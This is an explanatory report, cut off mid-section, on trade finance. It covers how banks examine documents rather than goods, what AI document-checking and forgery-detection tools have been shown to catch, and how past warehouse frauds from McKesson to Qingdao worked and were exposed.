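# When automated document checks replace physical inspection in trade finance

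## What trade documents say, and who looks at the goods

Trade finance is the credit and payment guarantees that banks and other lenders provide to companies that buy and sell goods, mostly across borders. A cargo can take weeks to arrive. The seller wants to be paid when the goods leave and the buyer would rather pay when they arrive, so a lender covers the gap, often for 90 to 180 days (Niepmann and Schmidt-Eisenlohr, 2026, *Trade Finance Activities of U.S. Banks*). Lenders seldom see the goods. Their staff check invoices, warehouse receipts and bills of lading before the lender pays, and software now does a growing share of that checking. Whether this leads to less physical inspection, with fewer independent people counting, weighing, sampling or testing the goods, depends on who was inspecting them to begin with.

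In a hypothetical example, a trading company stores 10,000 tonnes of aluminium ingots in a warehouse near an Asian port and plans to sell them to a manufacturer in Europe. At an assumed price of $3,000 a tonne, the ingots are worth $30 million.

### In the warehouse

When the ingots arrive, the warehouse operator counts the bundles, perhaps weighs them, and issues a warehouse receipt, which states that the operator holds certain goods for a named party or for whoever holds the receipt. The operator has seen the metal but has probably not tested it, and relies on the smelter's certificate for the purity.

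The trader can already borrow against the ingots. A bank might lend $24 million and take a pledge over them, or it might buy them outright while the trader promises to buy them back later. The second arrangement keeps the borrowing off the trader's balance sheet. In *Rethinking inventory finance*, Basquill quotes Eric Chen, a Singapore commodities specialist, who considers lending on stored goods safer than lending on invoices, provided the lender does it properly, because the goods still have value if the borrower fails. But Chen warns that once the goods have gone, recovering the money through the courts is extremely costly.

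Conventus Law (2017) points out that warehouse receipts, unlike London Metal Exchange warrants, are not documents of title, so a lender should not rely on an endorsement to transfer possession of the metal. Instead, the lender has to take the receipt to the warehouse operator and get the operator to acknowledge the lender's interest in the goods. The law varies by country, and American law does recognise a negotiable warehouse receipt as a document of title.

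### Onto the ship

The manufacturer has never dealt with the trader and does not want to pay in advance. It asks its bank for a letter of credit, which is the bank's promise to pay the trader once the trader presents documents that comply with stated terms. The terms might require an invoice, a packing list, a full set of bills of lading, an insurance policy and a certificate of weight and quality.

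The trader writes the invoice and packing list itself, and may do so before any of its staff have seen an ingot. A contractor at the warehouse packs the metal into 400 containers, 25 tonnes in each, and seals them. The trader gives the shipping line a description of the contents, and the line copies it onto the bill of lading. The bill is the carrier's receipt for the cargo and, if negotiable, also gives its holder the right to claim the goods. The line puts much the same description in the manifest, a list of everything aboard that it compiles largely from what shippers declare.

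The shipping line's staff saw 400 closed containers, so the bill of lading will read something like "400 containers said to contain aluminium ingots". The carrier confirms that it received that many containers on that date, in apparently sound condition from the outside, but it only repeats the shipper's description of the contents. If the containers turn out to hold something else, how far the clause protects the carrier depends on the law that governs the bill.

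Banks routinely accept bills of lading with a "said by shipper to contain" clause. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), or UCP 600, sets the rules for letters of credit and binds the parties to any credit whose text adopts it. Article 26(b) makes bills with this clause acceptable. Article 27 requires a "clean" bill, which means only that no remark on it expressly declares the goods or their packaging defective, and a carrier that sees only a closed container has little to remark on.

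### Payment against documents

After the ship sails, the trader presents the documents to the bank, which has at most five banking days to examine them. If the bank refuses to pay, it must give notice of every discrepancy, meaning every point on which a document fails the terms of the credit. Under ICC article 14(d), the data in the documents need not be identical but must not conflict. Unless the credit counts the goods in packing units or individual items, article 30(b) allows the quantity to vary by 5% either way, so a credit for 10,000 tonnes will generally also cover a shipment of 9,500.

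The trader's bank may advance the money against complying documents. The manufacturer's bank may pay the trader and give the manufacturer some months to repay. It holds the bill of lading as security, then releases it so that the manufacturer can collect the cargo.

Nobody at either bank has opened a container, and the rules do not require them to. Under article 5, "Banks deal with documents and not with goods, services or performance". Under article 14(a), the bank decides "on the basis of the documents alone" whether they "appear on their face" to comply. Article 34 frees the bank from responsibility for forged or inaccurate documents, and for the weight, quality and even the existence of the cargo. An examiner who passes a flawless set of documents for 400 empty containers has done the job correctly, and the manufacturer generally bears the loss, since it still has to repay its bank.

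The rule applies more broadly than many buyers expect. Suppose the manufacturer's credit requires the metal to be 99.7% pure but names no document to prove it. Under article 14(h), the bank disregards that condition. To get any protection, the manufacturer must have the credit require documents, signed by someone else, that cover each of its concerns about the aluminium.

### Without a letter of credit

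Most trade involves no letter of credit. On open account, the trader would ship the aluminium, send the documents straight to the manufacturer and wait perhaps 90 days for payment. Sanchon's *Market dynamics remain unchanged*, describing an industry brief from May 2026, puts the current share of world trade on these terms at 80%.

That number is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Kanlic and Snow, in *Trade finance automation*, put the share at about 85%, but their source is a 2021 magazine article. An online summary of the Wolfsberg Group's *Trade Finance Principles* (2019), a standard against financial crime from an association of global banks, gives approximately 80%. The standard itself, which the group issued jointly with ICC and BAFT, gives only "the majority". "About four-fifths" is probably best read as an industry convention.

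Measurements of letters of credit all show that they cover a small share of trade. TXF's *The global role of trade finance* (2016) reported that they covered 12.5% of world trade, based on data from the interbank messaging network SWIFT. For the United States, Niepmann and Schmidt-Eisenlohr give 7.6% of exports and 1.8% of imports in 2013. They estimate that the quarterly volume behind American exports then fell from about $43 billion to between $15 billion and $25 billion in 2024. In May 2026, Global Trade Review's *The return of the letter of credit* reported that HSBC and Citi had seen demand jump in recent months, though from a low base.

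The trader doesn't have to wait 90 days for the money. The manufacturer's debt is a receivable, which the trader can sell at a discount to a factor, a firm that pays now and collects from the manufacturer later. BCR's *FCI figures show global factoring hits €4tn as receivables finance keeps growing* puts worldwide factoring volume at €4.039 trillion in 2025, including domestic invoices. The Trade Register commentary from ICC (2025) includes a forecast that revenues from receivables finance will grow 4.2% a year to 2029, compared with 3.1% for documentary trade, the business built on letters of credit and similar instruments.

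A factor sees an invoice and perhaps a copy of the bill of lading. It has bought the manufacturer's promise to pay, so it has little reason to send anyone to weigh aluminium. The more natural check is direct confirmation, which means asking the manufacturer whether it owes the money, through contact details that the trader did not supply. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Code of Best Practices* (2020), which a working group of 28 banks drew up for commodity lending, suggests, among other measures, that the lender have an unrestricted right to deal with the debtor in this way. A bank that only handles the payment for an open-account sale, without lending, sees even less and, as the Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT note, will not generally know what the payment is for.

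### Agreement, origin and truth

A lender holding any of these papers can ask three questions. The first is whether the documents agree with the terms of the deal and with one another (agreement). The second is whether the party named on each document issued it (origin). The third is whether the statements in each document are true (truth).

If the invoice is for 10,000 tonnes of aluminium and the bill of lading is for 8,000, the documents don't agree, and a competent examiner will catch the discrepancy at a desk. If every number matches but the trader made the bill on its own computer, the problem is the bill's origin. Comparing the documents may never reveal this, but a call to the shipping line probably would. If the line did issue the bill, for 400 containers it loaded, but the containers are full of slag, the documents pass on both agreement and origin, and the $30 million is still lost.

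A trade document can be accurate when issued and become false later. A warehouse receipt that was accurate on Monday is false on Tuesday if a truck has taken the metal away overnight. Documents also have to be right about who owns the goods, as well as whether they exist. All 10,000 tonnes of aluminium may be in the warehouse while two banks have each lent on it without knowing of the other, which is double financing. In *Beyond fake invoices*, a sponsored article, Bhinder (2026), a lawyer who works on the collapse of trading firms, attributes the underlying weakness to the layers of documents, intermediaries and jurisdictions between a cargo and its financing. No single person in the chain knows everything about the trade.

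Document examination under UCP 600 checks whether documents agree with each other and with the terms of the credit. It judges origin only by appearance and does not test whether the documents are true. This applies to both clerks and software. A machine-certified document is one that others rely on because software has passed it as compliant, consistent or authentic. The danger is that someone who relies on it later will take "compliant" to mean that its contents are true.

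A bank can find out whether trade documents are true only by checking them against evidence from outside the documents the borrower presented. Physical inspection is the most direct check of this kind on the goods, but a surveyor who weighs every ingot cannot tell from the weight whether another bank has a claim on them.

### Who looks at the goods

Inspection companies and independent surveyors carry out most commercial inspections of goods. They weigh, sample and test at loading or discharge, usually because a buyer or seller has hired them, and they issue a certificate. Under a letter of credit, the seller normally presents that certificate, so the bank receives the inspection as one more document to read. If the credit requires a certificate from an "independent" inspector without naming one, ICC article 3 allows anyone except the seller to issue it, including the seller's relatives.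 Some firms are trying to shorten the route from inspector to bank. Trade Treasury Payments' *TTP Liquidity Brief* reports that the inspection company Bureau Veritas has a partnership to link its documents directly to letter-of-credit processing. That could help banks confirm where a certificate came from, but it would not by itself put more inspectors at the port.

Even when a surveyor has inspected the cargo, the bank may never see the findings. The ICC's *Consolidated draft opinions July 2024* (2024) describes a dispute over a bill of lading that gave the condition of the cargo "as per" a named company's survey report. The credit did not require the report, and the seller did not present it. The issuing bank objected that it could not tell whether the bill was clean without the report.

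For stored goods, the lender can hire a collateral manager, a firm that takes control of the metal and releases it only on the lender's instructions. A cheaper option is stock monitoring, in which someone visits and reports on the metal but doesn't control it. Lawyers Basquill interviewed recommend one or the other when the borrower owns the warehouse. Lenders also send their own people. Conventus Law calls regular visits critical and says the visitor should match the lot numbers on the receipts with those on the metal.

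Customs officers also open some containers. They look for unpaid duty and prohibited goods, and they report to the state, so a lender will not normally hear what they found. Finally, the manufacturer unpacks the ingots and melts them. That may be the most thorough inspection, but under a letter of credit payable at sight it usually happens after the bank has paid.

It is harder to tell how much inspection takes place. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial supervisor, examined selected banks' commodity lending in 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *MAS' Information Paper on Governance and Risk Management of Commodity Financing* (2025), MAS found that some banks had no baseline standards for accepting a warehouse operator and that on-site visits were inconsistent. Some banks checked ship movements only where they had a direct loan exposure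 to the customer. The summary gives no rate of inspection. The Association of Banks in Singapore suggests that lenders have the right to inspect goods "where applicable" but sets no frequency, so a bank could follow the suggestion without visiting a warehouse.

American data have the same gap. Niepmann and Schmidt-Eisenlohr use three sets of regulatory returns which, as they describe them, record loans, claims and letters of credit, but not whether anyone inspected the cargo. A supervisor could fill the gap without much trouble, at least for the largest banks, because five lenders account for more than 75% of the trade finance loans in the loan-level returns.

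### What would count as decay

Banks never inspected most cargoes. In much open-account trade they see little more than a payment, and the rules for letters of credit require them to work from documents. A bank that pays for 400 containers unseen would have done the same thirty years ago, so the payment is not evidence that inspection has declined. To show a decline, one would have to compare current practice with what that lender, or someone acting for it, did before.

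Inspection decay is a decline from that baseline in frequency, thoroughness, the inspector's skill and independence, or effect on lending. Inspections become less frequent when a collateral manager who counted the aluminium every month starts coming twice a year. They become less thorough when a visitor who used to weigh a sample of bundles and check lot numbers now only photographs the front of the stack. Skill and independence can decline even if visits are just as frequent, for example when the lender replaces a metals surveyor it chose itself with a warehouse employee. Inspections lose their effect on lending when the lender files a report of 500 missing tonnes and rolls over the loan, where it would once have stopped the next advance. A bank that tracks only the number of visits will notice only the drop in frequency.

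Inspection frequency is easy to express as coverage, the share of financed goods, by value, that someone physically inspected within a stated period. Coverage can mislead, because it also changes with the lender's mix of business. Suppose a lender has $100 million out on stored metal, all of it inspected, and $100 million on invoices for goods that nobody inspected. Its coverage is 50%. If its invoice lending grows to $300 million and those goods also go uninspected, coverage falls to 25%, even though inspectors visit every warehouse as often as before.

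## How software examines trade documents, and how well it does

Document-checking software does the job of a bank's document examiner. It reads the letter of credit and the seller's documents and compares them. Much of this material is still on paper. Standard Chartered's *Augmented intelligence* cites a United Nations estimate that 95% of bills of lading are physical documents. Vendors build their systems differently, but all follow much the same steps, which the $30 million aluminium shipment can illustrate.

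### From scanned page to decision

The software first converts the scanned page into text by optical character recognition and works out which pieces of text belong together, for example that "10,000" sits in the column headed "tonnes". Layout matters a lot. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system from the Bank of Montreal on about 1,000 documents from Canadian mortgage applications. On rules that contained a condition, the system got 3% of checks wrong when it kept the layout as structured text, while the same language model got 65% wrong when given only the page images. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025, and current models probably read images much better.

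The software then extracts a fixed list of fields, such as the port of loading, the shipment date, the quantity and the invoice total. It can check whether the numbers are consistent. For example, 10,000 tonnes at $3,000 a tonne should come to $30 million. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) compared two extraction tools, and 93% of one tool's outputs passed consistency checks, against 80% of the other's. A failed check can mean that the software misread a digit or that the invoice is wrong. A pass means only that the numbers are consistent, which can also be true of a forged invoice.

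The credit needs similar treatment. It usually arrives as a SWIFT message, with one field that lists the required documents in free text. The aluminium credit might ask for "bills of lading to order of issuing bank, marked freight prepaid, notify applicant". The software has to split this into conditions it can test. *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write each condition in a fixed form that gives the document, the field, the type of comparison and the expected value. In this case, the bill must be to the order of the manufacturer's bank, its freight terms must contain "freight prepaid", and it must name the manufacturer as the party the carrier notifies on arrival. If the model leaves out a condition, no later step will check it.

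Comparing the documents is difficult because UCP 600 allows their data to differ as long as they do not conflict. Choi and colleagues' program standardises the text first, so that "Co., Ltd." matches "Company Limited". Even then, a strict comparison will reject a harmless difference in how two documents write an address, while a loose one might find "freight prepaid" in "freight prepaid to Singapore only" and pass a bill that does not comply. For arithmetic, Shu and colleagues had the language model write a formula and an ordinary program calculate the result. Without this method, errors on one group of arithmetic rules rose from 7% to 56%.

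Most systems also screen for financial crime by comparing the names of the buyer and seller with sanctions lists. *How LLMs are transforming trade finance operations*, by Somasekhar and Collaku, two executives at the vendor Cleareye, lists further checks that their product makes: tracking the vessel, searching for bad press, and looking for inflated or deflated prices and duplicate invoices. Some of this evidence comes from sources other than the trader. For example, a ship's recorded position can contradict the date on a bill of lading, though it does not show what is in the containers.

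Finally, the software routes the doubtful points to a person. Standard Chartered expects the uses of AI it describes in trade finance, including document checking, to need a "human-in-the-loop" for now, because AI models sometimes invent things. An examiner might reread the whole set of documents, or might look only at the points the software flagged and so not find anything it missed.

### Which banks use it

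HSBC is the largest recent case. Atkins (2026), in *HSBC goes proprietary on AI trade doc checking*, reports that the bank has built its own system, Smart Checking, and uses it in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to HSBC, the software does the high-volume, repetitive work and specialists handle the exceptions.

Most other banks have bought a product. Atkins, summarising the vendors' own websites and announcements, reports that JP Morgan and Lloyds chose Cleareye, Deutsche Bank and SMBC chose Traydstream, and BNP Paribas and ING use Conpend. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in June 2026 that NatWest was adopting Cleareye to examine documents against ICC rules and screen for money laundering. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Bank uses artificial intelligence to check trade finance documents* describes the same two uses at Lloyds, and FF News' *Lloyds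 Bank Partners with Cleareye.ai to Provide Cutting-Edge Trade Finance Tech Solutions* says the deal covers trade loans as well as letters of credit. Standard Chartered announced a checking engine with IBM in 2019, but Atkins could not establish whether the bank still uses it.

Smaller banks are interested too. For an earlier feature, *Are robots coming for your job?*, Atkins spoke to the First National Bank of Omaha, which had six full-time trade operations staff and was about to choose a vendor so that it could handle more business without hiring many more people.

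Customers of South Korea's Hana Bank can use the software themselves. An article in the ICC Digital Library describes a service, available since May 2025, that lets exporters submit their documents online and find and correct discrepancies before they ask for payment.

These reports show who uses the software and for what, but not what share of presentations it examines or how many of those a person also reads in full. HSBC declined to answer Atkins's questions about its system.

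Most performance claims come from vendors. Traydstream's chief executive, Sameer Sehgal, told Atkins that the product can do 50–70% of the "mundane" work and usually finds many more mistakes than a person does. Somasekhar and Collaku claim that Cleareye cuts processing time by up to 40%. East & Partners (2025) repeats the platform Mitigram's claim of more than 95% accuracy and adds that accuracy is "no longer in question". A 2026 article in the ICC Digital Library says AI detects irregular invoices more accurately but gives no figure. None of these sources explains how the results were measured.

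The software's speed is easier to measure than how many discrepancies it catches. According to Global Trade Review, banks judge the software by results such as faster examination and fewer false alarms in sanctions screening. A system could do well on both and still miss a large share of discrepancies.

### A test on 345 real cases

Choi and colleagues at the Hana Institute of Technology published the most informative public test in November 2026. Hana Financial Group supported the research. The researchers do not name the bank that supplied the cases or say whether Hana Bank's live service uses the model they tested.

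The researchers collected 345 real cases from one institution. Each consisted of a bill of lading, an invoice and the credit's requirements for them. Three in-house annotators with trade finance experience split the requirements into separate conditions and judged whether the documents met each one. The researchers then excluded requirements outside their list of 38 fields and those they could not check from the records, such as endorsements on the back of a bill, leaving 2,817. The documents failed 86 of these, across 64 cases. The other 281 cases were compliant.

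Because banks cannot send these records to an outside service, the researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model with 9 billion parameters that runs on a bank's own computers. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 synthetic examples and no real credits. The model wrote the conditions, and an ordinary program then looked up the values and computed each result.

They evaluated examination at four levels:

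- Detection measures whether the system noticed each condition in the credit. The fine-tuned model noticed 93%.
- Reconstruction measures whether it reproduced each requirement exactly, including every "and" and "or". It did so for 86%.
- Verification measures whether its verdict on each requirement matched the annotators' verdict. It matched for 82%.
- Completeness measures whether it got every requirement in a case right, along with the final decision. It managed this in 47% of cases.

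The share of final decisions that a system gets right is a nearly useless measure, though most vendors and buyers would probably look at it first. A rule that passes every case without reading anything gets 81% of the cases right. It also gets 97% of the individual requirements right, because so few of them fail. A vendor's claim of 95% accuracy could therefore describe an excellent product or one that detects no problems.

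| System | Compliant cases refused (of 281) | Discrepant cases accepted (of 64) | Correct final decisions | Cases examined completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "pass" | 0 | 64 | 81% | 0% |
| Small model, one prompt | 43 | 58 | 71% | 0% |
| Small model as an agent that looks up fields | 243 | 11 | 26% | 0% |
| Small model writes conditions, after three examples | 201 | 5 | 40% | 26% |
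| Fine-tuned model writes conditions | 132 | 16 | 57% | 47% |
| Annotators' own conditions | 56 | 17 | 79% | 68% |

The single-prompt system looks like the best of the automated systems on final decisions only because it accepted nearly every case. It wrongly accepted 58 of the 64 discrepant cases (false acceptances). The agent wrongly refused most of the compliant cases. Of the automated systems, only the fine-tuned one correctly decided more than half of the compliant cases and more than half of the discrepant ones.

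The fine-tuned model found 39 of the 86 failing requirements, practically the same as the 37 found by the version with three examples. False acceptances still rose from 5 to 16 with fine-tuning, mainly because the version with three examples had refused more cases of every kind, often for the wrong reason.

The reason a bank gives for refusing documents under a letter of credit matters. The fine-tuned model refused 48 of the discrepant cases, but in at least 9 of them it missed the real discrepancy and flagged something else. Under article 16 of UCP 600, a bank can't add objections after it has given notice of refusal. If the seller shows that the stated objection is mistaken, the bank may have to pay against discrepant documents.

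The last row of the table shows how the same program performed with conditions the annotators wrote themselves. It caught only 49 of the 86 failing requirements. It missed the other 37 because of loose text searches of the "freight prepaid to Singapore only" kind. Overly strict comparisons also led it to fail 145 requirements that the documents met. A better language model would write better conditions, but it would not fix the program that applies them. Letting a strong model judge whether two statements conflict might help, but the study did not test that.

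The test was easier than real work in one respect, because people had already checked every value the systems used, so no system could lose points by misreading a scan. The test also left out the packing list, the insurance policy, the certificate of weight and quality, and any conditions stated elsewhere in the credit. No bill of lading in the sample carried a remark about damaged goods. The rates for discrepancies are rough because they are based on 86 failing requirements from one institution and a single run of each system.

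### What the rates would mean for 1,000 presentations

Suppose a bank runs 1,000 presentations through the fine-tuned system, with the study's error rates and mix of compliant and discrepant cases.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepant | 139 | 46 | 185 |
| Compliant | 383 | 432 | 815 |
| Total | 522 | 478 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to look at 522 presentations and would find nothing wrong in 383 of them. The other 139 deserved a flag, but the software would have flagged at least 26 of these only for a mistaken reason, so the examiner could not simply confirm or dismiss the point on the screen. If nobody read the 478 presentations that passed, 46 of them, or about one in ten, would go through with discrepancies.

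The bank should not use that last proportion as a forecast. The study covered only some of the requirements on two documents, so its share of discrepant cases (19%) is not the rate at which real presentations fail. If half of the presentations were discrepant and the error rates stayed the same, the software would pass 390, of which 125 would be discrepant. To know how reliable a pass from its software is, a bank would need its own discrepancy rate, from a sample that experienced staff had examined in full.

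Choi and colleagues conclude that a system with these error rates cannot run on its own, and recommend using it alongside examiners. Its log would show an examiner which conditions the software checked and what evidence it used. But the fine-tuned model failed to check 238 of the 2,817 requirements, and the log does not show these omissions. It is also unknown whether the flags save examiners time, because the study did not include examiners at work.

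### Stronger models and human examiners

A 9-billion-parameter model is small by 2026 standards, and the leading models would very likely read letters of credit better. There appears to be no published test of a leading model on real ones, but tests on other financial work give some idea of what might still go wrong.

*FrontierFinance* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded, on building financial models. They extracted information from source documents well and worked about 20 times as fast as human analysts, but they followed instructions inconsistently, omitting some requirements. In document examination, a check omitted this way would leave no record in the log.

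Long documents may also be a problem. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) measured how well language models find errors in financial documents, using a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. The score fell from 40% to 17% as the documents grew from about 2,500 words to 50,000. Neither test used trade documents, and newer models may have narrowed both gaps, so these results may not predict how a product will do, but they are a reason to test it on long presentations.

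The comparison with people is weaker still. Choi and colleagues treated the annotators' judgements as the correct answers, so their study cannot show how often examiners are wrong. The annotators reviewed one another's work instead of judging the same cases independently, so there is no measure of how often they would have disagreed. Choi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Khalil and Kerbache that compared AI-based checking with human checking, and a 2025 review that reports little quantitative validation of the commercial products.

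Sehgal may well be right that software finds mistakes that tired people miss. Nobody has published how many of the 86 failing requirements a busy examiner would find in the same documents, so it is hard to judge whether the software's 39 is a poor result. A bank could measure this by having two examiners check the same sample separately, then running the software on it.

### Software that looks for forgeries

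Comparing documents does not establish who made them, so some software also looks for signs of forgery.

One way for software to check a document is to test it against rules about what a genuine one should look like. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2025) describes such rules for passports, birth certificates and driving licences. A rule might test whether the issue date was a working day in the issuing country, or whether the document's number is unique. The most complicated rule tests whether the number fits the issue date by comparing it with the numbers on other documents of the same type. A bank could do something similar with bills of lading if it held enough genuine ones from the same shipping line. Since a genuine document can break a rule, a warning is only a reason for an expert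 to look.

Software can also check the image for traces of editing. Older tools look for irregularities around the edges of altered text, but image-generating AI can now make changes that leave none. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, assembled 27,000 AI-made document images and tested nine existing detectors on equal numbers of real and synthetic documents. The detectors averaged between 51% and 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

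Detection is difficult partly because most of a document is blank. Fu and colleagues found that the useful traces cluster around dense text, while detectors usually examine the centre of the page. When they trained their own detector on documents and directed it to the densest text, accuracy rose to 85%. But it stayed at 50% when Nano Banana 2, a recent image model, had edited documents that were electronic from the start, such as PDF invoices that were never printed.

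These rates would look worse in a bank, where most documents are genuine. In a preliminary test on photographed documents, Fu and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on 5% of genuine documents. The best detector caught 59% of the AI-made documents. If 10 documents in 1,000 were forged, that detector would catch about 6 of them and flag about 50 genuine ones.

A forger can edit a genuine document instead of generating an image of a fake one. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, had AI agents edit the text inside genuine PDF files, which kept the original fonts and layout. The agents turned 47 real bank statements, payslips and tax forms into 134 forgeries in the names of three invented loan applicants. The researchers then hired three people with experience of reviewing loan documents and gave each of them one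 applicant's file, without mentioning that anything was false.

Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements raised a concern that pointed to an actual edit. All 14 involved mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. The reviewers sometimes thought a page looked edited, but the features they pointed to were also in the genuine originals. They raised no valid concern about any of the 31 documents in which the agents had left no mismatch. The result is exploratory because the study had three reviewers and no genuine documents for comparison. Some of the researchers are also linked to Scam.ai, a company that works on detecting such fakes. The result still suggests that experienced people catch good forgeries by comparing details, and rarely by how a page looks.

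Software should be better than people at comparing details. The reviewers caught 5 of the 78 documents whose only mismatches were with another document in the file, and a program can make that comparison every time. Hana Bank's service lets honest exporters correct discrepancies before presenting their documents, but a forger can use a similar tool to do the same. Nobody seems to have measured how often forgers do this. Still, the possibility is a reason to expect that consistency will become weaker evidence that documents are honest.

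Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that image generators could imitate the look of identity documents but not the structural details a forensic examiner would check, and argues that people may be overestimating the risk of forgery. This finding is more reassuring for passports than for trade documents, because a commercial invoice has few security features to get wrong.

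Telling staff to be more suspicious could also make them reject genuine documents. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked people to tell real from synthetic evidence in legal disputes. They rejected real receipts and lists 51% of the time, often because of creases or a crooked photograph.

### What a perfect result would leave unknown

Suppose the software read every page correctly, found every discrepancy and recognised every forgery. For the aluminium shipment, the bank would then know that the documents agree with the credit and with one another. It would also know a good deal about their origin, including that the shipping line issued the bill of lading and that nobody had altered it.

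Software checks would add little to what the bank knows about whether the documents are true. The invoice, the packing list and the bill of lading all take their description of the cargo from the trader, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the description is accurate. A forgery detector would not flag a false invoice on the trader's own letterhead, because the document itself is genuine. An inspector's certificate would add an independent statement, and the software could confirm that the certificate was authentic, but not that the inspector had opened the right containers, or any at all.

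A perfect check of a warehouse receipt would not show whether the stored metal was later stolen or whether another bank had also lent against it.

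## Frauds with stored goods, and what exposed them

Borrowers have repeatedly raised money on stored goods that did not exist, belonged to someone else or already secured other loans, even though goods that stay in one place should be easier to check than a cargo at sea. The six cases below span 85 years. The amounts are not strictly comparable, because some are money raised and others are losses.

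| Case | Sum | How long it ran | Did anyone look at the goods? | Question that would have caught it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson and Robbins, 1938 | $19 million of invented assets | More than 10 years | The auditors did not | Truth or origin | A suspicious treasurer |
| Salad oil, 1963 | About $150 million lost | About 6 years | Yes, but the borrower fooled them | Truth | Bankruptcy after prices fell |
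| Qingdao, 2014 | About $2.3 billion raised | 18 months | Nobody compared the whole stock with all the claims on it | Origin for the fakes, truth for the repeated pledges | An investigation at the port |
| Access World receipts, 2017 | More than $326 million raised | At least 18 months | Yes, and the metal was real | Origin | The warehouse's authentication check |
| Chen Xi's aluminium, 2022 | $1.1 billion raised | More than 4 years | Unclear | Truth | Lenders found metal missing |
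| London Metal Exchange nickel, 2023 | About $1.3 million of metal | Unclear | Not inside the bags | Truth | Bags of the wrong weight |

### Drugs that did not exist

The president of McKesson and Robbins, a large American drug wholesaler, called himself F. Donald Coster but was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. He and his brothers recorded fictitious trades in raw drugs in the company's books. The Securities and Exchange Commission reported in 1940 that about $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets did not exist. About $10 million of this was inventory, much of it supposedly in Canada, and $9 million was money supposedly owed by invented customers.

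The auditors, Price Waterhouse, compared the stock records with purchase documents and written confirmations. They all agreed because the brothers had forged them. Nobody from the firm inspected the drugs, and auditing standards at the time did not require it.

The fraud came out in December 1938. The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, had wondered why such a profitable division never produced any cash, and he discovered that the credit reports on its main trading agent were forgeries. Checking the warehouses for the recorded goods would have exposed the fraud at least as quickly as checking where the reports came from.

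In 1939 the American accountants' institute made two procedures a normal part of an audit. Auditors were to be present when a company counted its stock, which is a form of physical inspection, and to confirm receivables directly with the customers who owed the money.

### Oil on top of water

In the salad oil fraud, Anthony De Angelis ran Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, which kept soybean oil in a tank farm at Bayonne, New Jersey. Inspectors did visit the site. An American Express subsidiary was the warehouse keeper and issued receipts for the oil. Banks and brokers lent against the receipts largely because they trusted the American Express name.

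The inspectors measured the depth of liquid through a hatch in the roof of each tank and took a sample. Oil floats on water, so Allied could fill a tank mostly with water and leave a layer of oil on top. Some tanks had a narrow chamber of oil directly under the hatch. Pipes joined the tanks, so Allied's staff could also pump the same oil from one tank to the next ahead of the inspectors. In 1960, an anonymous caller warned American Express that there was water in the tanks. The company investigated but kept issuing receipts.

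De Angelis had used the loans to bet that oil prices would rise. When prices fell in November 1963, his brokers demanded cash that Allied did not have, and the company went bankrupt. The creditors learned what was in the tanks only after it failed.

These receipts would have passed a check of origin, since the American Express subsidiary had issued them, but the quantity of oil they listed was false. The inspectors did check the quantity, but with a method the borrower understood and could prepare for. A sample from the bottom of each tank would have exposed the water, and measuring all the tanks at the same time would have defeated the pumping. A desk check against official statistics would also have exposed the fraud, because Allied claimed to hold more vegetable oil than the statistics showed for the whole country.

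### The same metal, pledged again

In December 2018, a Chinese court convicted Chen Jihong, who founded and chaired the Chinese metals company Dezheng Resources. *Fighting trade-related fraud* (Dann, 2023) cites the court's findings that from November 2012 to May 2014 his firm obtained 12.3 billion yuan with fake receipts or certificates for aluminium, alumina and copper in the ports of Qingdao and Penglai. It raised another 3.6 billion yuan from 13 banks by pledging the same cargoes repeatedly. The two sums total about $2.3 billion at the late-2018 exchange rate. Reuters' *Marex Spectron warned by executive of fraud risk* puts the fraud at $3 billion, and reports a 23-year prison sentence for Chen and a $440 million fine for Dezheng.

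The fraud became public in June 2014, when the port blocked some shipments while it investigated. Engineering News' *Paper trail on metal loans ended in fakes as banks lose millions* adds up the sums that Standard Chartered, Citigroup and Standard Bank disclosed and gets almost $648 million. Citi and the trading company Mercuria then went to court in London over which of them should bear a $270 million exposure.

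A lender can usually expose a fake receipt by asking the supposed issuer about it, provided the issuer is honest. That was doubtful at Qingdao, where, according to Conventus Law, the trader colluded with port companies to issue fraudulent receipts. A lender who called the warehouse might have been told that everything was in order.

Repeated pledging is harder to catch, even for a lender that sends an inspector. According to Conventus Law, one bank was supposed to have 73,000 tons of aluminium in warehouses that held only 60,000 to 70,000. The firm considers such mismatches relatively easy to find, and this bank could have counted the metal and come up at least 3,000 tons short. But an inspector for a smaller lender with a claim on, say, 10,000 tons would have found that much and reported that the collateral was there. To discover the fraud, someone had to add up all the lenders' claims and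 compare the total with the stock. After Qingdao, several firms proposed shared registries of pledged goods to solve this problem.

It is still uncertain how much metal there was. Metal Bulletin's *The biggest warehouse frauds of recent times* reports the port operator's statement that the fraud involved about 400,000 tonnes of material, including 80,000 tonnes of aluminium ingots, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller count. Bermingham's *Fraud rocks Asian trade finance, again* notes that three years later, outsiders still could not settle the question because the warehouses were locked down.

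### Forged receipts for real nickel

The next large fraud involved real nickel and did not require bribing warehouse staff. The nickel was in Asian warehouses run by Access World, which was owned at the time by the commodity trader Glencore and was called Pacorini for part of the period. Straits, a Singapore trading firm, held the genuine receipts or had pledged them to its own lenders.

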